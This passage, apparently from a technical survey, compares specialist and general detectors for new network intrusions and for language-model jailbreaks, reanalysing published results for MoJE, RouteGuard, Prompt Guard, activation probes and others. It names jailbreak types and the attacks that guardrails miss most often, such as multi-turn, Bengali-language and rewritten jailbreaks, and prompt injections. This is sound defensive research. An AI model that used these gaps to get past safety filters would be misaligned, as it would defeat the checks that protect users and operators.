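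The test set contained 311,029 connections from the KDD Cup data, including 19,091 from attack types absent from the training data. Giacinto and colleagues compared both versions with the winner of the 1999 contest.

| System | New attacks detected | False alarms, as published | False alarms, as a share of benign connections | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, looser rule | 80.69% | 6.03% | about 31% | 0.2487 |
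| Ensemble, stricter rule | 20.70% | 1.54% | about 8% | 0.2635 |
| KDD Cup winner | 7.03% | 0.11% | about 0.6% | 0.2331 |

The published false alarm figures seem to be shares of all connections, not just benign ones, which makes them look much better than they are. The evidence is the number of missed attacks. Under the looser rule, the ensemble missed 19.31% of the new attacks, or about 3,690 connections. The paper puts all missed attacks, old and new, at 1.42%. If that were a share of attacks, which make up about 81% of the test set, the total would be under 3,600, fewer than the new attacks alone. As a share of all connections, it would be about 4,420, which is possible. If the false alarm figures use the same base, dividing them by the benign share of the test set, just under a fifth, gives the rates for benign connections in the fourth column.

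On this reading, the looser rule detected four in five new attacks but also flagged almost a third of ordinary connections, so few security teams could use it. The alarms that the stricter rule removed had covered 60% of the new attacks and about 23% of benign connections, so the looser rule did separate the two to some extent. But most of the new attacks that the ensemble caught were flagged by detectors that also flagged a lot of normal traffic.

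#### Why the figures do not rank the designs

The specialists caught 81% of new attacks and the single classifier caught 7%, but the three systems in the table have very different false alarm rates, so these figures don't show that specialists are better at detecting new attacks. With only one result per system, we can't tell how many each would catch at the same false alarm rate, such as 31% of benign traffic. Changing only the decision rule, with the same 14 detectors, reduced the share of new attacks caught from 81% to 21%.

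The systems differ in more than their number of detectors. The contest entry assigned each connection to normal traffic or one of four attack categories, so it was not strictly a general detector. The contest judged entries by their average penalty, with 4 points for missing an attack that gained access from outside and 1 or 2 for a false alarm. The winner had the lowest average penalty even though it missed 93% of the new attacks.

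The choice of decision rule may also have benefited from the test data. Giacinto and colleagues set the extra threshold partly because they had seen denial-of-service attacks labelled as probes in their first results. If those results came from the test set, as the order of the paper suggests, the new attacks were no longer entirely unseen when the researchers chose the rule.

The attacks may also not have been entirely new. Boeder and Januchowski point to two attacks in the 1998 traffic from which the KDD data come. Both send unusual web requests, with addresses full of slashes in the attack called back and many headers in apache2, but only back appears in the training data. Boeder and Januchowski ask whether detecting apache2 after training on back counts as zero-day detection. The resemblance may have mattered less in this ensemble, because the 14 detectors the researchers kept did not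 include one for back. The 80.69% figure is also a percentage of connections, so an attack type with thousands of connections could dominate it.

### Word-count specialists for jailbreaks

*MoJE* (Mixture of Jailbreak Experts) compares specialists with single classifiers for language models and avoids one of these difficulties by giving both the same inputs. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) trained one small classifier for each of four jailbreak datasets. The first contains plainly harmful instructions, and the second contains attempts to make a model reveal a secret password. The third adds machine-generated strings of odd text to harmful instructions, and the fourth collects jailbreaks that people had shared online.

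Each classifier's only input is a count of how often each of about 30,000 words and punctuation marks appears in a prompt, so word order is lost. The researchers trained each specialist on one jailbreak dataset and a shared pool of benign prompts, so these are two-class detectors, unlike the one-class detectors in the network ensemble. For each dataset they tried logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They kept whichever did better on a measure that favours few false alarms.

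#### The maximum-or-average rule

MoJE returns the highest of the four scores if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise returns their average. Some invented scores illustrate the effect.

| Scores from the four specialists | Highest | MoJE's score | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.49, 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.15 | No |

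At a threshold of 0.5, the averaging never changes a decision, because any specialist score of 0.5 or more triggers an alarm and the average of scores below 0.5 is also below 0.5. As in the network ensemble, the combined detector flags every input that at least one specialist flags, and no others. Each specialist can also add its own false alarms.

The average does matter if a defender lowers the alarm threshold to catch more unfamiliar attacks. With a threshold of 0.3 and the switch between maximum and average still at 0.5, the second prompt in the table would raise an alarm and the third would not, even though the third received the higher score from a single specialist. When every specialist scores below 0.5, MoJE gives higher scores to prompts that slightly resemble every known attack than to prompts that more strongly resemble just one. This might help detect an attack that mixes several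 techniques, but it would make a new variant of a single technique harder to detect.

#### Results on known attacks

The researchers also trained two general detectors, logistic regression and XGBoost, on all four jailbreak datasets together, using the same features as MoJE. They tested on a held-out fifth of the data, so the results show how well each design detects known attacks. They report the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks). The last column gives approximate false alarm rates derived from these figures and the dataset sizes.

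| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE | 90.4% | 96.6% | about 0.14% |
| Single XGBoost classifier | 88.0% | 97.1% | about 0.12% |
| Single logistic regression | 89.9% | 91.2% | about 0.4% |

The test contained only about 530 jailbreaks. MoJE caught roughly 13 more of them than XGBoost and raised about three more false alarms among nearly 12,000 benign prompts. It caught about three more than logistic regression and raised far fewer false alarms. This is a modest advantage for the specialists on attacks they had trained on. Chance could account for some of it, especially since a random split puts very similar prompts in both the training and test sets. The third dataset repeats the harmful instructions of the first with odd text attached, so the same request could appear in training in one form and in the test in the other.

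#### Results on new datasets

Cornacchia and colleagues then tested MoJE on three attack datasets, AART, AttaQ and XSTest, that it had not been trained on. XSTest also contains benign prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones. A fourth dataset, BoolQ, is entirely benign. Next, they trained a specialist for each of the three attack datasets, added the new specialists to the original four and ran the tests again.

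| Detector | AART detected | AttaQ detected | XSTest attacks detected | XSTest false alarms | BoolQ false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE, four specialists | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MoJE, seven specialists | 94.0% | 60.4% | 47.3% | 8.6% | 0.04% |
| ProtectAI | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 16.0% | 39.6% | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 84.0% | 84.6% | 78.2% | 8.6% | 0% |

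The original four specialists detected almost nothing. This is more worrying because a new dataset does not always contain a new class of attack. One specialist had trained on plainly harmful instructions, but it did not help at all with AttaQ or XSTest. It may have learned the wording of its own dataset rather than anything general about harmful requests. Fomin's probe had a milder form of this problem with its two sets of harmful requests.

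The imbalance in the training data makes such a failure more likely. The smaller jailbreak datasets have 512 prompts each, while the benign pool has more than 59,000, over a hundred times as many. A classifier trained on those proportions is likely to treat a prompt as benign unless it contains words typical of the known attack. A harmful request in different words then gets a low score from all four specialists, so the maximum of their scores is also low.

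The added specialists raised detection sharply, but by then the attacks were known. The second row of the table therefore shows how quickly the ensemble can learn, not how well it handles an unseen attack. False alarms on XSTest also rose, from 0% to 8.6%, but the increase probably reflects very few prompts, since the published percentages would fit three false alarms out of 35 benign prompts.

The researchers did not run their single logistic regression and XGBoost classifiers on the new datasets. The experiment therefore shows that the word-count specialists failed, but not that a general detector with the same features and training data would have done better. A single classifier that relied on the same words could have failed just as badly.

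The commercial and openly released detectors in the table cannot fill this gap. Llama Guard, a single detector, caught 78% of the XSTest attacks, while the enlarged MoJE caught 47% at the same false alarm rate. But Llama Guard is a seven-billion-parameter language model, and Cornacchia and colleagues say they did not know what training data the other detectors had used. ProtectAI, another single classifier, did no better than the original MoJE. It was trained on prompt injections and jailbreaks, so plain harmful requests may have been outside its training too. These two single detectors differ from each other much more than specialists and single classifiers differ on the known attacks.

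### Specialists trained against other attacks

A third way to train a specialist is to include other attacks among the examples it must reject. This makes it better at identifying its own attack, which is often the reason for having a specialist, but also trains it to reject attacks that don't resemble its own.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, built network specialists this way, with each one treating its own attack as positive and everything else, including other attacks, as negative. The test puts each attack campaign entirely in either the training or the test data, so that nearly identical traffic from one campaign cannot appear in both. In some cases the held-out campaign used a tool that was missing from the training data but belonged to a known category of attack, which is a mild form of the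 unseen-attack problem.

On the CIC-IDS2018 dataset, a specialist for distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood one target, detected 68.4% of the attack's traffic, while a classifier that had to choose among all the categories identified only 0.2%. A specialist for infiltration (activity inside a network after a break-in) detected 58.7%, compared with 18.1% for the classifier. On an older dataset, UNSW-NB15, every specialist but one detected more than 95% of its own attack.

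These gains come partly from naming attacks correctly, not from detecting more of them. If the all-category classifier labels one kind of flood as another, it would still raise an alarm. A general detector is therefore the better comparison for detection. Campos trained several on CIC-IDS2018, and the one with the highest recall detected 68.6% of attack traffic, with 87.0% of its alarms correct. That recall pools all the attacks, so it does not show how well the detector did on floods alone, but it does show that the specialist's 68.4% is less remarkable than the jump from 0.2% makes it look.

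Only 50.3% of the flood specialist's alarms were for the right attack. Benign traffic or other attacks could have set off the rest, so this percentage does not give a false alarm rate. An alarm for the wrong attack still has some value to a defender who only wants to know that something is wrong, but it could do harm if each specialist triggers an automatic response. Campos suggests locking accounts after a password-guessing alarm and limiting traffic after a flood alarm, and neither would help much against the other attack. Campos tested the specialists one at a time and leaves open whether combining their alarms would help.

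#### Specialists for kinds of harm

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison for language models. Its system, RouteGuard, has five specialists, which cover unsafe actions by AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. Each is a copy of the small language model Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters), tuned to list any violations in its own area and to output "none" otherwise. Another model selects which specialists check each conversation.

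Training each specialist to output "none" for everything outside its area reduces overlap between the five. But it also trains all five to output "none" for an attack that fits none of their areas. The system labels a conversation safe when every specialist it consults outputs "none", so training that better separates the known categories could also make the system miss attacks that fall outside them.

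Among known categories, specialisation helped most with the unusual ones. Mo and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines precision and detection rate into a score out of 100. The specialist for agents scored 94.4, while a single model of the same size, trained on all the categories, scored 80.6 there. The gap was smaller in cybersecurity, 83.7 to 80.6, and the single model scored slightly higher in non-violent misconduct. At the largest model size, eight billion parameters, the single model also scored higher on social risks.

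The researchers then tested RouteGuard on two datasets from sources that they had kept out of training. These contain 6,663 conversations between them.

| System | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Unsafe conversations, F1 | Naming the category, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8-billion-parameter router | 87.1% | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| Single tuned Llama Guard 3 | 84.8% | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| Single tuned Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 81.5% | 36.9 | 23.1 |

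RouteGuard was far better than Qwen3Guard, the single model from the same family, but its F1 for unsafe conversations was almost the same as Llama Guard 3's. Its clearest lead over Llama Guard 3 was in naming the category of harm. A comparison with Qwen3Guard alone would make specialisation seem responsible for a large gain that a different single model nearly matched. F1 also doesn't show the false alarm rate, so two systems with equal scores may make quite different mistakes.

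The held-out sources are not new attack classes, because the same 15 categories of harm apply to them. Mo and colleagues list rapidly emerging threat types among what their test does not cover. BAGEL's results on held-out datasets also leave open how well it would detect a new class of attack.

#### Specialists for places and for labels

Specialists can also cover different points where an attack can arrive. *MAS-Guard* (2026) protects AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. It uses three specialists that can run in parallel. One looks for injected instructions in what the user writes, and another looks for them in the results from tools. The third checks whether an action that would change something, such as deleting a file, fits what the user wanted.

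The first two depend on recognising an injection. The third could catch an attack with unfamiliar wording, provided that the attack leads to an action the user did not want. Because it specialises in a consequence that many different attacks may share, it could cover a much wider range of attacks than a specialist in one technique. It would not help against an attack that only changes what the agent says. Each specialist in *MAS-Guard* also applies only to the event types declared for it, so no specialist would examine an attack that arrives through an unlisted event type.

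A set of specialists may have no way to reject an input as unfamiliar. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) used a series of classifiers, each trained to separate one type of jailbreak from the others, to label prompts whose type was unknown. They were more than 80% accurate. The classifiers were meant to sort prompts already known to be jailbreaks into known types, so they would label a new type of jailbreak as one of the old types.

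Errors in the machine-made labels matter for testing as well as for defence. The researchers used these labels in later experiments on new jailbreaks. If up to a fifth of them are wrong, some prompts of the type under test may remain in the training data, mislabelled as another type. A detector would then have seen a few examples of the supposedly unseen class, and its result would look better than it should.

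### How wide each specialist's region is

The three-feature example from the first section lets us compare these kinds of training directly. Suppose a defender trains one specialist for A, the symbol-scrambling attack, and another for B, the role-play attack.

In the two-class version, each specialist learns to separate its attack from benign prompts. A differs from the benign centre only in odd characters, where A scores 0.9 and the benign centre 0.1, so a natural boundary is halfway, at 0.5. The specialist for B uses the same cut-off for role-play wording. U1, the unseen attack that combines both techniques, triggers both specialists because it scores 0.8 on each feature. U2, the very long prompt with a hidden instruction, scores only 0.1 on each, so neither specialist detects it.

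In the one-class version, each specialist accepts anything within 0.3 of its attack. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the three features. U1 is √(0.1² + 0.7² + 0²), or about 0.71, from both A and B. U2 is about 1.13 from each of them. Both unseen attacks are outside both regions, so the ensemble misses them.

A specialist trained against other attacks may learn yet another rule. Suppose the specialist for A subtracts the role-play score from the odd-character score and raises an alarm above 0.4, while the specialist for B does the reverse. Each gives its own attack 0.8 and the other attack −0.8, which separates A from B very well. But both give U1 a score of zero, the same as the benign centre, because each subtracts the score for the other technique.

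| Input | Cut-offs at 0.5 | Regions of radius 0.3 | Difference above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks A and B | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| U1, both techniques | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| U2, very long prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless long contract H | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The cut-offs do better on U1 because their regions are wider. The specialist for A covers every prompt with an odd-character score above 0.5, whatever its other features, while the one-class region is a small ball around the attack. The ball still covers mild variants, such as a weaker version of A that scores 0.7 on odd characters and is therefore only 0.2 away from the original.

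The cut-off's wider region also includes harmless prompts. A request for a murder-mystery game might score 0.1 on odd characters, 0.55 on role-play and 0.1 on length. The cut-off flags this request, but it lies 0.35 from B, just outside the one-class region.

The defender could catch U1 by enlarging the one-class regions to a radius slightly above 0.71. The benign centre is 0.8 from A, so a typical benign prompt would still pass, but a harmless prompt with a few lines of computer code and an odd-character score of 0.2 would be 0.7 away and would raise an alarm. Something similar may have happened in the network ensemble, where the rule that caught most of the new attacks also flagged nearly a third of benign connections.

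Enlarging the regions enough to catch U2 would take a radius above 1.13, which would also include the benign centre and the harmless contract, about 1.10 from each known attack. Lowering the cut-offs enough to catch U2 would also flag the benign centre, because the two have exactly the same odd-character and role-play scores. Wider specialists can catch new attacks that share features with old ones, but U2 differs from ordinary prompts only in length, and nothing about A or B indicated that length was a sign of an attack.

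## A single general detector: when known attacks teach it about new ones

A general detector trains on the same examples as the specialists, but with all the attacks pooled under one label. Training favours features that many attacks share over features that identify a single attack, because shared features help separate more of the attack examples from benign inputs. The detector can catch a new attack that has enough of these shared features. If the new attack differs from benign inputs only in other ways, the detector has no basis for flagging it.

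In the three-feature example, odd characters distinguish attack A from benign prompts, and role-play wording distinguishes attack B. Length doesn't help, since both attacks are as short as a typical benign prompt. A simple general detector would therefore add the odd-character and role-play features. The benign centre scores 0.2 and both known attacks score 1.0, so a natural threshold is halfway, at 0.6.

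| Input | Odd characters plus role-play | Alarm above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign centre | 0.2 | No |
| Known attacks A and B | 1.0 | Yes |
| U1, both techniques | 1.6 | Yes |
| U2, very long prompt | 0.2 | No |
| Harmless long contract H | 0.2 | No |

U1 scores highest because both of its techniques add to the total. The two specialists with cut-offs at 0.5 also caught U1, so this example alone doesn't favour the general detector. The designs differ on weaker mixtures. An attack that scores 0.4 on each feature totals 0.8, which triggers the general detector but neither specialist. The general detector would also flag a harmless prompt that scores 0.35 on each, such as a question about the code for a game with dialogue, while the specialists would let it pass.

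U2 and the benign centre have the same total, so no threshold on it can separate them. If the benign training examples had instead included many long contracts, and none of the attacks were long, the detector could learn that length is a sign of a harmless prompt. It would then score U2 as safer than an ordinary question.

### Nine classes of network attack

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, ran a full class hold-out on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of simulated traffic with nine classes of attack. They removed each attack class in turn, trained a general detector on the other eight and benign traffic, and measured how much of the missing class it caught. They tested a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of 50 decision trees.

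They also described the same traffic twice, once with the dataset's original 49 features and once with 43 features based on NetFlow, a format that routers use to summarise connections. In both cases they removed addresses, port numbers and times so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the attackers' machines. The table gives the detection rate for each held-out class, rounded to whole percentages.

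| Held-out class | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original features | Neural network, NetFlow | Random forest, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90% | 94% | 81% | 59% |
| Fuzzers | 20% | 15% | 76% | 51% |
| Generic | 96% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service | 93% | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| Analysis | 84% | 81% | 88% | 88% |
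| Backdoor | 99% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Shellcode | 97% | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| Worms | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *False alarm rate* | *0.15–0.60%* | *0.06–0.38%* | *0.19–0.34%* | *0.10–0.16%* |

In 30 of the 36 tests, the detector caught more than 80% of a class it had never trained on. The 1999 systems did much worse on new attacks. The clear exception is fuzzers, which send a program random input to find what makes it crash. With the original features, the share of fuzzers each detector caught fell by about 70 percentage points when that class was missing from training.

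The NetFlow features raised the detection of fuzzers from 20% to 76% for the neural network and from 15% to 51% for the random forest. The attacks were the same, so much of their apparent novelty depended on the choice of features. But the NetFlow features also lowered the random forest's detection of exploits from 94% to 59%. On average across the nine classes, they raised each detector's detection rate by about seven percentage points without increasing false alarms.

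The low figures for fuzzers came with unusually few false alarms. With the original features, the random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.06% when fuzzers were held out, compared with 0.33% to 0.38% when any other class was held out. The neural network showed the same pattern. Fuzzers may look more like benign traffic than the other attacks do. Including them in training would then move the detector's decision boundary closer to benign traffic, which would explain both the extra detections and the extra false alarms. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed fuzzers, but the published figures don't show how many.

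Some of the figures may be high because the held-out class wasn't very different from the rest. Campos trained classifiers to name the classes in the same dataset, and the classifiers labelled many of the analysis, denial-of-service and shellcode connections as exploits. Training on exploits therefore exposes a detector to traffic much like those three classes, even when they are held out.

The false alarm rates are probably optimistic too, because Sarhan and colleagues split simulated benign traffic at random between training and testing.

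### Distance from the known attacks

Sarhan and colleagues explain the differences in detection rate between classes by how far each class lies from the others. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For each feature, they compare the data without the held-out class to the data with it, then average the distances over all features. They report that classes with a large distance had low detection rates.

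This holds fairly well with the NetFlow features. Exploits and fuzzers had distances of 1.0 and 0.9, far above the other classes, and the detectors missed them most often. It doesn't hold with the original features. Generic attacks were the most distant class, at 1.0, but the neural network caught 96% of them. Exploits and fuzzers were equally distant, at 0.5, but the detectors caught at least 90% of one and at most 20% of the other.

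The measure also depends on class size, because adding a large class to a dataset changes the overall distribution more than adding a small one, however strange the small one is. By Campos's counts, the three largest attack classes in UNSW-NB15 are generic (215,481 of the 321,283 attack records), exploits (44,525) and fuzzers (24,246). These are the same three classes that had large distances with the original features, so the distances may largely reflect size.

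Even a better measure of distance would leave out the direction in which a new attack differs from known ones. In the three-feature example, a prompt with the maximum score of 1 for both odd characters and role-play is 0.91 from each known attack, and the general detector catches it easily. A harmful request with the same feature values as the benign centre is closer to the known attacks, at 0.80, but the detector misses it. A new attack can be far from the known ones and still be easy to detect, as long as it differs from benign inputs in a way the detector has learned to detect. This could be why the neural network did so well on generic attacks, although Sarhan and colleagues didn't test it. It doesn't explain why the random forest, with the same training data, caught only 59% of them.

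### Held-out campaigns and other networks

More recent results on network traffic are less encouraging. Campos tested general detectors on held-out attack campaigns and on a different dataset from the one they trained on. The paper doesn't list false alarm rates, but its other figures imply the approximate values below. XGBoost is the decision-tree method used in the previous section's jailbreak experiments.

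| Test | General detector | Detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 47.4% | about 3% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 91.2% | about 0.3% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | Random forest | 68.3% | about 11% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | XGBoost | 23.5% | about 0.1% |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | Random forest | 40.1% | about 8% |

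With a random split of CIC-IDS2017, the best detectors had caught 99.7% of the attack traffic. Errors in the data, rather than a failure to generalise, seem to have caused much of the fall to 47.4%. The same method caught 91.2% in the corrected version, where other researchers had repaired connections that the original software split or labelled wrongly. Campos also kept only successful attacks in that version, which may have made the test easier.

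In the two results for 2018 traffic, the random forest seems to generalise far better than XGBoost, but it also raised around a hundred times as many false alarms, so such comparisons need to take the false alarm rate into account. These tests are also not pure class hold-outs, because the two datasets contain mostly the same kinds of attack, launched on different networks. A detector can therefore do badly without meeting a new class.

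Other recent papers do separate new attack types from known ones. *Jev-IDS* has a test set from NSL-KDD with 826 attacks of known types and 300 of new types, but all the new types belong to one of the four familiar categories. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) removes one type at a time and reports the average AUC, which could hide a weak class. In Sarhan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the neural network's average detection rate with the original features was 85.5%, even though its rate for fuzzers was 20%.

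### Held-out types of jailbreak

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* reports the jailbreak experiment closest in design to Sarhan and colleagues' class hold-out. Its detector is a version of BERT, a small language model, tuned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks of known types. The researchers then left each of five types out of training, one at a time.

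| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes a mode with unrestricted access | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a character to play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 92% |

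The first three types all try to persuade the model that it has special privileges, so removing one leaves two similar types in the training data. Ethical appeals have no similar type there, and the detector missed them most often. This fits the idea that a detector can recognize new types of attack by the features they share with known ones, although a gap of four to eight points is weak evidence.

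The types also share vocabulary. Jailbreaks in the dataset often mention OpenAI, apparently because they discuss the company's rules to set them aside, and many use words such as "ethics" and "guidelines". A detector could learn from role-play jailbreaks that a prompt about the developer's policies is suspicious, and so also catch an ethical appeal that mentions them. This would help less against a jailbreak that never mentions the rules.

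The results probably overstate how well the detector would do on a new type. The researchers give no false alarm rates for the hold-out tests. Errors in their machine-made labels may also have left some examples of the held-out type in the training data. For ethical appeals, they had only ten hand-labelled prompts to train the labelling program.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports almost complete transfer to new families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from an application's developer. The paper's detector, AdvGuard, caught at least 99.9% of each of four held-out families, with no false alarms on roughly 1,000 benign prompts per test. All four families have the same narrow goal, so even an attack with new wording has to ask for the system prompt in some form. Harmful requests in general share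 no single goal that a detector could learn.

### Training on varied attacks or on one

Tests on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, show more clearly what the training attacks contribute. In *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same detector, each on a different set of jailbreaks. JailBreakV includes several techniques, while FigStep has only one, writing the harmful request as text inside an image. They also tested both versions on JAMLLM, an attack that makes small calculated changes to an image's pixels. The detection rates below are at a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

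| Model protected | Training attacks | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | JailBreakV | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

Both versions did almost perfectly on the attacks they had trained on, so a test on known attacks could not have distinguished them. On JAMLLM, which was new to both, the version with varied training scored 42 points higher on one model and 8 points higher on the other. FigStep wasn't really new to that version, because JailBreakV includes attacks of the same kind.

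#### Shared neurons

Gan and colleagues also looked inside the models for the features that the attacks share. Their detector reads the activity of neurons, the individual units in each layer of the model, but only those that seem to help jailbreaks succeed. To find them, the researchers take a jailbreak that works and search for a set of neurons to switch off so that the model refuses instead. Each neuron *i* gets a number *m*ᵢ between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (switch it off), and the search minimises

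*λ* × (sum of all *m*ᵢ) + (penalty for not answering "Sorry").

The first term keeps the number of neurons small, and *λ* sets how much weight this gets. With the usual setting, fewer than 2% of neurons remained. A linear classifier then learns to separate jailbreaks from benign inputs using the activity of those neurons in several layers.

Between 96% and 98% of the neurons found with FigStep were also found with JailBreakV. This fits the uneven results in the table, since training on JailBreakV covers nearly all the neurons that FigStep uses, while training on FigStep misses some that the other attacks use. JAMLLM shared only about 30% to 40% of its neurons with JailBreakV, but that was apparently enough for the detector to catch most JAMLLM attacks.

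Switching off the selected neurons raised the chance of a "Sorry" from almost nothing to at least 20%, while switching off five times as many random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore contribute to the jailbreaks' success. They plausibly also explain why detection carries over, but this is less certain because the evidence is that the overlaps are consistent with the detection rates.

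#### Benign training data

A general detector also learns from its benign examples. Gan and colleagues kept JailBreakV as the attack data and changed only the benign training data. When the detector trained on varied questions about images, its false alarm rate was at most 2.2% on five benign datasets. When it trained on multiple-choice questions about images, the rate rose to between 17% and 35% on the four datasets it hadn't trained on. When it trained on text-only prompts, the rate was 20% to 29% on the four it hadn't trained on.

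This is probably because the detector learned to recognise the format of its benign examples, much as Fomin's probe could rely on the style of a dataset. Such a detector would also appear to catch new attacks well, because it would flag almost anything in an unfamiliar format. Its success on an unseen attack would then be very weak evidence of what it had learned from the known ones.

### Results at low false alarm rates

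A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a service with many users. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared detectors at a rate of 1% and found that most existing ones caught very few attacks. The paper's own method did better on most attacks but poorly on one called MML. A detector based on gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes inside the model, did better on MML, so no single way of reading the model's internal state worked best for every attack.

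*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on text. The researchers trained an activation probe, like Fomin's, on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts were mostly plain harmful requests, without the jailbreak techniques used in the test. They tested the probe on 12 families of jailbreak, with thresholds set on prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the average detection rate over the 12 families.

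| Model the probe reads | AUC | Detected, 5% false alarm target | Detected, 1% false alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The probe learned something useful about jailbreaks from plain harmful requests, since it did far better than chance on every model. But at a false alarm target of 1%, it missed more than half of the jailbreaks. Its best average detection rate was 41.6%, and the three other detectors in the study that read a model's internal state did no better.

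One family of attacks, which Tehabsim and colleagues call SAA, puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds a string of odd text. At the 1% target, the probe caught none of these attacks on any of the four models. A much simpler detector, which measures how improbable the text is, caught all of them on three models, even though its average over the 12 families was only 9% to 17%. The probe's training examples apparently didn't teach it to detect the odd text.

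These results depended heavily on the benign prompts used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, the Llama-2 probe caught 95.4% of jailbreaks but falsely flagged 19.8% of real users' prompts. Resetting it on real prompts lowered false alarms to 4.0% and detection to 70.5%. The probe's benign training examples also included Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. A hold-out test can likewise understate false alarms if its benign inputs come from the same source in training and testing, even when the attacks are completely new.

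#### When new examples displace old ones

More varied training helped in Gan and colleagues' experiment, but adding an attack does not always improve detection of the others. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with a fixed collection of benign and malicious examples. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with SAA-style prompts. For comparison, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

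On Llama-3, the SAA-style examples raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, at a false alarm target of 5%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.9% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell both for SAA, from 35.7% to 32.4%, and for the other families, from 41.7% to 9.5%. MTK differs from an ordinary classifier because it raises an alarm when a prompt's position among the examples is unusual for a benign prompt. Still, the experiment shows that examples of one attack can change how a single detector scores all the others.

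### Differences between published guardrails

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors for language models, often called guardrails, and tests 13 configurations against nine types of jailbreak. This isn't a hold-out test, because the researchers didn't control which attacks were in each guardrail's training data, but the results do show how much a single classifier's detection rate can vary between types of jailbreak. The table gives detection rates for an early version of Prompt Guard and for GuardReasoner, a larger language model that reasons step by step before it decides.

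| Attack | Prompt Guard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared online | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful request with optimised odd text (GCG) | 92% | 100% |
| Rewritten by another language model (TAP) | 6% | 93% |
| Split into innocent-looking parts (DrAttack) | 6% | 64% |
| Written in Bengali (MultiJail) | 0% | 65% |
| Spread over several turns (ActorAttack) | 0.5% | 26% |
| Spread over several turns and adapted (X-Teaming) | 0% | 4% |

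Prompt Guard caught all the jailbreaks shared online and 92% of the requests with optimised odd text, but no more than 6% of any other type in the table. GuardReasoner caught a much wider range of attacks, but it also missed most of those that spread a request over several turns. A missed attack can still fail because the protected model may refuse it. With Prompt Guard, for example, only 4.4% of the Bengali prompts led to a harmful answer.

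Each guardrail ran at its own threshold, so the detection rates were not measured at equal false alarm rates. The highest false alarm rate among the 13 configurations was 22.1% on harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, and 8.3% on ordinary instructions.

Wang and colleagues also tested five guardrails based on language models on 203 prompt injections, a different threat from the jailbreaks the guardrails mainly target. The guardrails missed between 51% and 91% of the injections. A prompt injection need not ask for anything harmful, so a detector that has learned to recognise harm may miss it.

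### General-purpose models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector if it is asked whether a prompt is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares this approach with products built to detect harmful prompts. The title refers to a well-known argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods designed around human expertise.

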